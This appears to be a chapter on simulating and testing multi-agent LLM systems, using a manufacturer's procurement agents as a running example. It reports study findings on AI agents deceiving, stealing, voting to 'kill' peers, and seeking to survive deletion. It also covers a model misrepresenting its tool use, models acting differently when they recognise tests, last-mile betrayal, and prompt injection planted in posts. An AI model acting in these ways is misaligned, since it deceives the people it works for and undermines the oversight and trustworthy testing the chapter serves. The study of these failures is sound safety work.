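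A ratio measures amplification after a fault better than the subtraction used for formats, because there is no original version of the damage to subtract. The team runs each simulation with and without the fault, keeping demand and deliveries the same, and takes the difference in cost as the loss. It then divides the total loss by the loss from the first agent that acted on the error. The following figures are illustrative and assume that nobody stops the 105K order.

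| Agent | Loss | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 94,500 surplus kits bought at $20 and resold at half price | $945,000 |
| Procurement | Rush surcharge of $3 on 105,000 kits | $315,000 |
| Production planning | 6,000 hours of overtime at $45 | $270,000 |
| Production planning | Lost profit on postponed products | $360,000 |
| Logistics | 200 cancelled trucks at $900 | $180,000 |
| Logistics | Three warehouses for three months at $50,000 a month each | $450,000 |
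| **Total** | | **$2,520,000** |

Procurement alone loses $1,260,000, so the other two agents double the loss, giving an amplification factor of 2,520,000 / 1,260,000 = 2. Reid and colleagues use "financial amplification factor" more broadly to mean the total dollar cost of one wrong figure, here about $2.5 million. The company needs both numbers because the ratio is sometimes undefined. If the manager rejects the rush order after the planning agent has booked overtime, the first agent's loss is zero, but the company has still lost money.

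The team should also inject errors of several sizes. A forecast of 105,000 is so strange that someone may question it, while a forecast of 15,000 could pass every check. The smaller error would create a surplus of only 4,500 kits, but if such errors are common and nobody ever stops them, they may cost more in a year than the large ones.

Recovery is the time the system takes to return to within a set distance of the matching run without the fault, if it ever does. This time depends on what the team measures. The production schedule might be normal again within two weeks of someone cancelling the plan. But if the company cannot resell the 94,500 surplus kits and uses 160 a day, the stock will take 591 working days to return to normal, far longer than any planned run. Reid and colleagues also suggest measuring the time to discovery, which is how long a human supply chain manager takes to trace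 the trouble back to the misread chart.

### Emergence World 2

The largest recent experiment of this kind is Emergence World 2, the successor to the virtual towns described earlier. The company Emergence ran seven identical worlds for 16 days and introduced phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns, as Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*. The run began on 29 June 2026, and the company published its results on 15 September, according to HuffPost's Greek news report *Πείραμα με AI agents*. All the agents in a world used the same model.

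Agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация* describes a further injected event, a false claim that human lawmakers were about to shut the agents' world down. Agents who believed the experiment might end looked for ways to survive deletion. Agents using GPT-5.5 also dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while those using Gemini 3.5 Flash began writing wordy messages full of jargon.

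These outcomes are worth testing further, but the design cannot establish that the injected events caused them. Each of the seven worlds ran on a different model, and none had a matching world without those events. The Grok world, for example, ended on the fourth day when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The Grok agents in the first Emergence World had also died within about four days, so the new collapse may have had nothing to do with phishing or false news. The injected events may not have caused the language drift either, which occurred in every world.

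Cost may be one reason for the missing comparison. *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports more than 850,000 model calls and nearly 50 billion tokens for the experiment. At the invented price used earlier, $1 per million tokens, the seven runs would cost about $50,000, and adding a twin for each world would double that. A company with a narrower question can afford the twins by making its runs shorter.

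### A test plan

For the 105K error, the manufacturer could divide 400 short runs as follows.

| Part | Configurations | Runs of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned system, no fault | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Planned system, wrong forecast in place | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Same fault, prompts in three other formats | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Same fault, another model for procurement or six months of memories | 2 | 30 | 60 |
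| The five other faults in the earlier table | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Same fault with 8 and 16 agents (two and four plants) | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| **Total** | **14** | | **400** |

The plan costs $7,360, assuming the earlier illustrative cost of $16 for a four-agent run and proportionally more for runs with more agents. With 60 runs of the planned system and 30 of a variant, the team will usually notice if containment falls from 90% to 60%, but will usually miss a fall to 80%. With 20 runs per fault, the team has a 96% chance of seeing a given consequence at least once if it occurs in 15% of runs.

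The plan compares 12 variants with the planned system. If none made a difference, 12 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Ye and colleagues use Holm's method to correct for this. The method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The team can also repeat any surprising result with fresh runs.

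There are too many combinations to test them all. With only two options for each of the 13 kinds of change in TRAILS, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 configurations, which would take almost 250,000 runs at 30 runs each. Changing one thing at a time takes 14 configurations but misses failures that need two changes together, such as a new model that can handle a shortened history only when the message format is simple. Engineers can look for these failures by choosing configurations so that every pair of options occurs together at least once. Seven configurations are enough to do this for 13 kinds of change with two options each. If one configuration fails, the team still has to work out which pair caused the failure.

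Ye and colleagues answer the objection about cost by advising teams to prioritize. They recommend varying what could plausibly produce the result a team relies on, trying several substantially different alternatives instead of two similar ones, and testing several model families before claiming that a result holds for LLM agents in general. A company that will deploy one model can skip testing other model families until it considers an upgrade. It should first test the changes that are likely soon after release, which for most companies are changes to the prompts and the model version, and the faults already recorded in its logs. It should also list the kinds of change it did not test, so that anyone who later makes one knows the earlier runs do not cover it.

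## Finding emergent outcomes in the records

The manufacturer's 400 runs will produce many records, and the team has to find the outcomes in them that tests of single agents would have missed. To do this, it needs a specific prediction based on those tests. The team can measure each agent alone, use the measurements to predict what the group will do, and then run the group. If the result differs from the prediction by more than chance can explain, the difference is emergent.

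In an invented example, the procurement agent questions a wrong forecast of 105,000 units in 90% of tests when it is tested alone. Managers who see only the order request stop 60% of the orders that get past the agent. If the two checks work independently, 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of wrong forecasts should lead to an order to the supplier. In the earlier example, 12 of the 100 runs with the wrong forecast did. If the true rate were 4%, 12 or more orders would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 100 runs, so the team has to explain the extra eight percentage points.

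The team should write down the prediction before the runs, including the rule for combining the measurements (here, independence). Otherwise almost any result can seem expected afterwards.

### A bias that no agent showed alone

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025. In most runs, 24 copies of one model played a naming game. A program repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each chose a letter from the same list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five rounds, but the prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group. The experiment covered three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

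With ten letters on the list, the groups settled on a single letter, as did groups of up to 200 agents. This is not very surprising, since the agents earned points for matching, but their choice of letter is more interesting. When the list held only Q and M, agents with empty memories chose them about equally often. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials. If only these first choices mattered, each letter should have won about half of the 40 runs per model, but M won more often with all four models.

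The result is less clear with ten letters because two of the four models already favoured some letters in the first round. Even 10,000 trials cannot rule out a preference of about one percentage point, which a group might amplify.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) predicted group outcomes by putting each LLM's first-round preference into a standard mathematical model of the game, in which agents never change their preferences. They compared the predictions with 1,000 simulated runs of 24 agents for each of four LLMs and eleven pairs of words. Phi-4 groups matched the predictions best, but still departed strongly from them for five of the eleven pairs. Some groups reversed their members' individual preference. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to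 settle on "gay".

The surplus also depends on group size. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that in groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew with group size.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections to the original experiment. They argued that a rule in the code, which keeps the last matching word, makes agreement almost automatic. They also suspected that the models had learned from their training data how such games end. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and named repeating a successful choice as the best move.

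In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that the models treated the game as having only two players. In a large group, different pairs first match on different letters, so if every agent stuck to its first successful letter, the group would not agree on one.

The objections are stronger against the agreement than against the bias, because knowing how coordination games work gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q. Some Llama 3.1 groups that had settled on the less favoured letter even switched to the other, although repeating the old one would have kept earning points.

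### When the surplus belongs to the single agent

The original experiment also contains evidence that single agents already had the bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave one Llama 3.1 agent a memory of two failed rounds, in which it had played M and then Q while its partners played the opposite. It chose M next in 84.8% of trials. When they swapped the two letters throughout the memory, an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q just as often, but this one chose Q in only 45.1% of trials.

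The first-round test missed this bias because the agent's memory was empty. The bias is a trait of the individual agent, and memories from the group bring it out.

Flint and colleagues used this to simulate very large groups with little compute. They made a table of how likely each model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then had simple programs draw their choices from it. The results closely matched those of groups of real LLM agents. With two words and a memory of five rounds, the table needs 1,365 entries, including those for the shorter memories in the early rounds. The shared bias is therefore emergent relative to first-round tests, although the full table predicts it. Anyone who reports an emergent outcome should state which measurements failed to predict it.

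The apparent surplus can be very large when a test leaves out one variable. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running a small Mistral model. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. If 2 of 10 had, the agent shared the post at most 1% of the time. If 20 of 100 had, which is the same proportion, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

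A prediction based only on the fraction of contacts treats these two cases as the same. For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, this prediction was wrong by up to half the population. When Baumann and Starnini measured single agents at every number of contacts, the predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the points at which a post suddenly spread everywhere. A close match is expected here because the agents had no memory and no information beyond the short prompt.

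Analysts can also mistake agreement among agents for influence. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a grid where each saw four neighbours' yes-or-no answers. The agents came to agree mainly because the model already leaned towards one answer, and the neighbours had much less effect.

The manufacturer's surplus of eight points could have a similar explanation. Suppose the procurement agent had thirty accurate forecasts in its memory during the simulation but an empty memory when tested alone. If the team repeats the single-agent test with those memories in place and the agent questions the wrong forecast only 70% of the time, the prediction becomes 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% and the surplus disappears. The danger is unchanged, but the company can now check for it with a small test of one agent.

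Flint and colleagues listed all their agents' memories, but a procurement agent's memories are free text, so nobody can list them all. The team can sample memories from the simulation and test the agent alone with each. If a surplus remains, the team should next look at what these tests leave out, such as delays, feedback between agents and the manager's workload.

### What to record

The team cannot do any of this without detailed records, and each kind of record has its limits.

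| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state | Whether an order, payment or delivery took place | Why an agent caused it |
| Actions | What each agent tried to do, including calls that the software refused | What the agent could have done but never tried |
| Messages | What one agent told another | Whether the message changed what the recipient did |
| Memory | What an agent had saved from earlier days | Whether a particular note affected a decision |
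| Reasoning text | What the model wrote about its choice | Whether that text reflects what drove the choice |
| Timing | Which messages an agent had received before it acted | Whether any of them caused the action |

The most useful item to record is the exact input to every model call. An agent's memory may contain last year's orders, but they cannot have influenced a decision if the scaffold did not retrieve them for that call. The team should also record both when each message arrived and when the agent read it.

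Reasoning text needs the most care. Flint Ashery and colleagues had their agents choose a letter before explaining the choice, so that the explanation could not influence it. In many systems, agents write their reasoning before they act. That text can affect the action because it becomes part of the history, but it may still omit other things that influenced the action.

Suppose the procurement agent writes that it chose supplier A for its reliability. The team can repeat the decision with the suppliers' quotes in a different order. If the agent then chooses supplier B, whose quote now comes first, and again gives reliability as the reason, the order probably determined the choice. The written reason is still a useful clue, but the team should test it before designing a fix around it.

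### Eleven measures of one town

Records of single events do not show how the whole system is doing. Akkil and colleagues calculated eleven indicators from the logs of the virtual towns in Emergence World. The table gives the main figure for each indicator in the three towns where agents survived.

| Indicator | Claude | Gemini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end, of 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
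| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 352 |
| Votes in favour of proposals | 98% | Between 55% and 85% | Close to 55% |
| Buildings that at least three agents visited | 88.2% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard tools that at least three agents used | 72.6% | 76.9% | 82.1% |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 360 |
| Declared relationships, as a share of those possible | 36% | 48% | 38% |
| Inequality of credits (Gini coefficient, where 0 is equal) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
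| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 15 |
| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 12 |
| New tools made by agents | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The towns' ranking changes from row to row. The mixed town leads on exploration and public writing, although seven of its ten agents died. The Claude town has no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, mostly the false pleas for credits mentioned earlier, so a team that looked only at crimes would have wrongly judged it the most honest town.

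A single number can also have opposite meanings. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour. The agents may have discussed their plans well and agreed on them, or they may have approved whatever came up. Akkil and colleagues treat 55% to 85% as healthy and anything higher as a sign of rubber-stamping, but those limits are their own judgement.

The voting rules may also have raised the figure. The proposer was counted as voting in favour, and a proposal passed automatically once six other agents supported it. With ten agents, a proposal could pass before the last three had voted. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal fits this explanation, since most proposals would have needed only six.

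Other records can help distinguish real agreement from rubber-stamping. The logs show whether agents opened a proposal before voting, and whether its author changed it after criticism. A more direct test is to submit a proposal that would clearly harm the voters, much as the manufacturer plants mistakes among its managers' requests.

### Language models as judges

A program can easily count votes, but recognising deception requires interpreting what agents wrote. Teams often give this work to an LLM judge, a model that reads the records and labels them. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 70,489 logged actions, and it flagged 81 as deception. They then compared every flag with the database, including the credit ledger and the vote and proposal records.

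The database confirmed 39 of the 81 flags as deception. Another 11 came from experiments in which Claude agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react, and Akkil and colleagues left these out of the count. Fourteen flags were wrong. In one, an agent had truthfully complained about a theft and an arson, and the judge labelled the complaint a fabrication. The remaining 17 concerned claims that nobody could check.

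Before this check, the Claude town had 29 flags and the mixed town had 28. Seven of the mixed town's flags were wrong but none of the Claude town's were, so applying one correction factor to both would have been misleading. The confirmed counts still overstate the number of separate incidents, because an agent that sent the same false plea to five others received five flags. The Claude town's 29 flags came from about six episodes.

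Akkil and colleagues also separated offers from completed deals. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the records confirm only two completed vote trades across all five towns, and no completed bribes. The manufacturer should likewise count messages that suggest avoiding an approval separately from orders that did avoid one.

Checking the judge's flags shows how often they were wrong, but not how many violations it missed. The judge received 50 actions at a time, with long entries cut to 300 characters, and when a call to it failed, the software recorded "no violation" for the whole batch. To estimate the misses, people have to label a sample that includes records the judge did not flag.

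In an invented calibration, the judge catches 80% of the false statements that human reviewers find and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. If it flags 3% of all messages, the true share of false statements, r, satisfies

0.80r + 0.02(1 − r) = 0.03

so r is about 1.3%. Only about a third of the flags are correct.

Now suppose the engineers shorten the agents' prompts, and the agents begin to write more bluntly. If the judge then wrongly flags 3% of honest messages, the total it flags rises from 3% to 4% even though the agents are as honest as before. The team therefore has to repeat the calibration whenever it changes the judge's model, the judge's instructions or the agents.

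A judge may share the weaknesses of the agents it checks. If the manufacturer uses the same model for both and shows the judge the original bar chart, the judge may also read 10.5K as 105K and mark the forecast as correct. Giving the judge the sales figure from the database avoids this. In Emergence World, the judge and the agents in the Gemini town came from the same model family, and Akkil and colleagues could not say how much this affected the count. Using another company's model as the judge may help, but only comparing its verdicts with human labels or known facts shows whether it does.

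### A common list of failures

Judges and human reviewers need shared names for what they find. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues introduced MAST, a widely used list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they developed it from 150 records of agents at work, with expert annotators whose agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect agreement. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agree 94% of the time.

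The 14 failures fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles; problems between agents, such as one misunderstanding another; and poor checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the full collection as 1,642 records from seven software frameworks, labeled by an LLM. Agreement between the human annotators therefore does not show how accurate those labels are.

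Some failures don't fit a single label. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three cases with the list, all from teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In the first, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the second, later agents turned weak evidence into a confident estimate. Both clearly matched entries on the list. In the third, the agents drifted towards a midpoint, which matched no single entry well. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because several causes can act together.

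Such labels help the manufacturer sort hundreds of failed runs and choose which to examine first. But a "poor checking" label isn't evidence that a better check would have prevented the loss.

### Finding the cause by replay

To find a cause, the team can restart a failed run from a saved state, as in the search for rare failures, and replace one message or agent. It then continues the run many times and compares the outcomes with those of unchanged continuations. The following figures for the 105K error are illustrative.

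| Restart point | Change | Orders shipped, of 100 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Before procurement reads the forecast | None | 12 |
| Before procurement reads the forecast | Forecast corrected to 10,500 | 0 |
| Before procurement reads the forecast | "Chart hard to read" added to the wrong forecast | 3 |
| Before the manager sees the order | None | 40 |
| Before the manager sees the order | Last year's order shown beside the request | 10 |

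The team needs the unchanged continuations for comparison. Even with the wrong forecast in place, 88 of 100 end without a shipped order. If the team corrected the forecast, restarted the run once and saw no failure, it would learn almost nothing, because the failure would probably not have happened again anyway.

Correcting the forecast prevents every shipment, so the misread chart was necessary for this failure. But the company cannot guarantee that an agent will never misread a chart. The other changes show where it could stop the error. A note of doubt from the forecasting agent cuts shipments from 12 to 3, and showing the manager last year's order cuts them from 40 to 10. The blame can't be divided in proportion to these reductions, because each change would prevent some of the same orders.

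The replacement has to arrive before any agent has read the original, or the agents' memories will contradict one another. It should also be a message the sender could plausibly have written. To test an agent instead of a message, the team can swap in a different model at the restart and keep the agent's memory. All the continuations in the table share the history of one failed run, so the team should repeat the comparison with several other failed runs before changing the system.

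Sometimes a bad outcome can't be traced to a single message. In the earlier order loop, the two agents kept adding 10% margins, and an order for 100 units grew to 1,083 after 25 exchanges. Removing the margin from any one message lowers the final order only to 985. Resetting one message to 100 units only restarts the growth from that point.

Replacing an agent gives a clearer answer. If the procurement agent always adds its margin to the original forecast, it orders 110 units, the planning agent raises this to 121, and the procurement agent brings it back to 110. Correcting only the planning agent also stops the growth, so blaming just one of them would be arbitrary.

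Replay can also miss a cause that has a duplicate. Suppose the wrong forecast reaches the procurement agent both in a message and through a shared file. Correcting only one may change nothing, because the agent still finds 105,000 in the other, and the team could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair would take too long, since even 40 messages form 780 pairs. The team can instead correct everything that comes from one agent or through one channel, and narrow the search only if the outcome changes.

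## What a simulation cannot show about emergent behaviour

Engineers can use replays to explain what happened in the manufacturer's runs, but the factory may still produce behaviour that no run contained. Some of this uncertainty comes from gaps in the simulation, and engineers can close some of those. The rest would remain even if they made no mistakes. The best argument for running the agents together is that their behaviour as a group is hard to predict from studying each one separately, and the same difficulty limits what engineers can conclude from the runs about situations they didn't simulate.

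### Why nobody can skip the steps

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system of many small parts that change from one moment to the next according to a rule. He calls a fact about the whole system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step after step. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that enters from outside and, if the rule involves chance, every chance event. For the manufacturer's agents, they would include the stock on the first day, each late truck and each random draw that picks a token.

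This definition is stricter than the one in the previous section, which counted an outcome as emergent if tests of single agents had failed to predict it. Better tests can make such outcomes predictable. A weakly emergent fact has no shorter derivation, so even an infinitely fast computer would have to go through the steps.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has five living cells: a column of three, one cell to the left of the middle and one to the right of the top. It grows and throws off debris for 1,103 steps before it settles down. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to learn this was to run the game from that pattern.

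In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting their result takes almost as many computational steps as running them. Even someone who knew the rules and the starting state perfectly would have no quicker way to find the result.

The argument for simulation therefore assumes that the rule and the external conditions together determine what the system will do, and that nobody can work out the result from them without going through the steps. If both assumptions are true, the only way to find out what the agents will do together is to run them.

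A simulation run shows only what happened in the system that ran. The deployed system will face somewhat different external conditions, and if there is no shortcut to running a system, there is no general way to work out how much the difference matters. In Conway's Game of Life, the five-cell R pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle, but without its left-hand cell it stops changing after three. Nothing in the shorter run indicates that one more cell would make such a difference. Even a perfect copy of the company wouldn't solve the problem, because the external conditions include next year's late trucks and token draws, which nobody knows yet.

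Nobody has proved that systems of LLM agents are irreducible, and a team can work out some facts about them without simulation. For example, the formula 100 × 1.1ⁿ gives the size of the order in the earlier loop. Bedau makes the same point about Life, where an empty grid obviously stays empty. The argument rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't establish which particular facts a team can predict.

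### What stays predictable

Many facts are predictable if the question is coarse enough. In the Game of Life, a glider is a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. People usually can't tell by looking at a random grid whether it will soon produce a glider, but they can run many random grids and count how many do to estimate the probability for the next one. That probability doesn't apply to grids that someone has arranged deliberately. For example, a grid with only a few widely spaced patterns that never change will never produce a glider.

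Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such coarse facts in 256 very simple systems. Each is a row of 0s and 1s in which a cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. They merged each group of neighbouring cells into a single cell and searched for a rule that correctly predicted how the merged cells change. They found one for 240 of the 256 systems. One of the 240, rule 146, produces patterns that look random, but its solid blocks of 1s shrink by one cell at each end per step, so a block of 27 will be gone after 14 steps, whatever surrounds it.

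However, the predictable fact may be useless. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and Israeli and Goldenfeld treat it as irreducible. One of the coarse descriptions they found for it is completely predictable, but it shows only that the sequence 01010 never appears after the start. They found no coarse description for the remaining 16 rules, and could not tell whether they would have found one with a bigger computer.

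Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that a fact that only simulation can reveal is weakly emergent only if it is also compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than the full list of details captures it. A coarse pattern such as "the warehouse overflows in the third week" would probably qualify, but the exact wording of a thousand emails would not.

The manufacturer should therefore expect to predict rates and totals at best, such as the share of wrong forecasts that end in a shipped order. It can have more confidence in a rate that returns to its earlier level after a disturbance. Bedau describes a simulated population of simple organisms that carry a gene for their own mutation rate. The mutation rate tended to fall within the same narrow range across runs. When the experimenters scrambled all the genes that guide the organisms' behaviour, the rate rose sharply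 and later returned to its earlier level.

Even a robust rate applies to the factory only if the factory resembles the simulation in the ways that affect that rate, and there are several common reasons why it might not.

### Causes missing from the environment

A simulation can produce a failure only if it contains the causes of that failure. Suppose the procurement agent's simulated inbox holds messages from colleagues and known suppliers. The real inbox also receives advertising from steel traders, including an offer of a large discount on orders above 100,000 kits. If the simulation contains no such offers, ten thousand more runs won't show how the agent responds to one.

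A simulation can also include the cause of a behaviour in a slightly wrong form. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Their simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Multiplying the forecast by the safety factor of 5 from the earlier example would still have given only about a quarter of the real rate.

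To find the source of their errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the users' requests were now the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated setting. Most of the largest errors did, including this one. They suspect that the simulation used different software from the live product to generate text. If the setting had matched perfectly, the largest error in any of the 20 categories would have been about 2.5-fold.

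Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that the blind spots from separate simplifications compound. For example, a failure that takes months to develop and involves an unusual tool will stay hidden if the team lengthens the runs but leaves the tool out.

The best remedy is to compare the simulation's inputs with real ones. The team can collect a week of the emails, files and reports that staff handle now and mark every item that the simulation could not have produced. If 140 of 1,000 emails come from kinds of sender that don't exist in the simulation, the team knows to add them. Staff can also recall past surprises. Neither method finds a cause that has never occurred. A live connection to news and weather might introduce one, but it makes runs harder to compare.

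### A boundary drawn too narrowly

Sometimes the simulation includes the right party but models it as a fixed part of the environment. The steel supplier's sales clerk, for instance, might be a script that answers once a day. Reid and colleagues caution that a company may believe it controls every agent in a system when a customer or supplier has started using one too. The company cannot force anyone to disclose this, because an agent can use the channel meant for people, and capable agents increasingly pass the tests websites use to keep software out.

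The change can matter even if the supplier's agent is polite and accurate. The order loop described earlier doubles an order in eight exchanges. That takes more than a week with a clerk who replies once a day, but at most 80 seconds with an agent that replies within ten seconds.

Reid and colleagues give another example, a demand forecasting agent that searches social media for early trends on the assumption that people wrote the posts. They cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, which recorded 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for any agent that read them. A simulation that supplies last year's posts as plain data would leave out such attacks.

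The team can find the right boundary by asking whether each part of the environment would behave differently if the agents did. If a part would, the team replaces its script with something that reacts and checks whether the results change. It can then continue outwards, for example to the supplier's own suppliers. It can reasonably stop when adding another party makes no difference, although one further out could still matter. The boundary can also move after release, when someone connects a pricing agent that was not in the test.

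### Agents that belong to someone else

Once the boundary includes other organisations' agents, the company may have to simulate agents it has never seen. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers according to the rules that bind all the agents.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What the company can test | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | The real agents together | Nothing that it has to guess about their set-up |
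| Federated governance | Several organisations, under shared rules | The real agents, if the others agree to joint exercises | How the other agents work inside |
| Open environment | No central authority | Substitutes, including hostile ones | Whom the other party represents, what it is after and whether it is an AI |

A company determines its tier by choosing where to deploy its agents. The manufacturer is in the first tier while people negotiate for its suppliers. It enters the second if it joins a marketplace where suppliers' agents trade under common terms. It enters the third if its procurement agent may buy from anyone on the web. The second tier is close to current practice. Agents from a company called Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, though people still negotiate for the suppliers.

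Without joint exercises, the company has to build substitutes. Another copy of its own agent is the obvious choice, but it hides one of the most likely problems. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" can mean the day the goods leave the supplier to one organisation and the day they arrive to another. Two copies of the same agent will probably read the field the same way, so the misunderstanding won't occur in the test. The team should therefore use substitutes with different models and instructions, preferably written by people who have worked for suppliers.

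Even a joint exercise can miss what the other side wants to hide. Tests can prove that an agent has a capability but not that it lacks one. Reid and colleagues describe a strategy called last-mile betrayal, in which an agent builds up trust over many dealings and breaks it when the stakes are highest. Such an agent has no reason to reveal itself in a low-stakes exercise. Safeguards that work against any counterpart offer better protection, such as human approval before an irreversible purchase or a cooling-off period during which the company can cancel. For the open tier, Reid and colleagues recommend testing against a capable adversary and giving the agent few ways to do harm.

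### People and agents who adapt

Releasing the agents changes the conditions the team tested them in. In an invented example, a procurement agent questions any price rise above 3%. After a few months, a supplier notices and starts raising its price by 2.5% every quarter. After two years the company pays 22% more, and the agent has not questioned any of the increases. A simulated supplier that sets its prices by a fixed formula would not learn to exploit this weakness.

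The company's own staff adapt too. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who see mostly correct outputs come to trust them, stop maintaining their own understanding of the task and eventually lose the skill to check it. A manager who catches eight out of ten bad orders in the first month may catch far fewer in the twelfth. Competitors also respond. A booking agent might pass its tests alongside a handful of other booking agents, then face dozens six months later, all competing for the same places.

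Users also find new uses for a model. Williams and colleagues expect new applications and connected tools to change what people ask of it. They do not treat their results as evidence about a model that gains substantially new abilities to act.

The team can include some of this by letting the simulated parties learn. It can reward the model playing the supplier for every extra dollar of profit, let that model keep notes between runs, and see what it discovers. It can also lower the simulated manager's attention over time, using figures from other jobs where people supervise automatic systems. Both methods rely on guesses about how particular people will behave, so they show what might go wrong but don't give a reliable rate. Reid and colleagues also recommend updating simulations regularly, because a test describes only the market that existed when it was built.

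### More agents, more combinations

The number of situations a system can be in grows much faster than the number of agents. Suppose each agent can be in ten situations that matter, such as having a full context or waiting for an approval. Four agents then have 10⁴ = 10,000 joint situations, and eight have 100 million. A team that inspects a 70-day run once a day sees at most 70 of them. Many joint situations will hardly ever occur, but nobody knows in advance whether the dangerous ones are among the rare ones.

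The design of the system can help more here than extra runs. The manufacturer's manifest allows messages along only four links. If failures depended only on the situations of two directly linked agents, the team would have 4 × 100 = 400 combinations to cover, which is manageable. A group chat would remove this advantage by linking every agent to every other. A stock file that all four agents can edit also links them all, but less visibly, so the team should count shared files as links.

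### Agents that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment, even if the simulation is accurate in every other respect.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are. They collected records of GPT-5.2 in real conversations, in simulated continuations of such conversations, and in traditional tests of mathematics, programming and misbehaviour. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each record came from a test. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

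That experiment shows what the model can recognise when asked. The researchers also measured how often it raised the subject unprompted while working. It explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would oversee or grade its work in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. The simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures.

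This is good evidence for building tests from real records. The manufacturer can build tests from its staff's past emails and orders, but it has no records of the four agents working together. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI also warns that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is in a simulation, even one built from real conversations.

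A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which Infobae describes, found that six models were all worse at respecting warnings in a test than in similar situations in real programming work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of what people usually fear, which is that models behave better when they notice a test. What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore an unexpected warning.

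The researchers did not assign these guesses at random, and they matched tests with real situations only approximately, so the guesses may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result means a team can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that the real system will always be worse than the simulated one.

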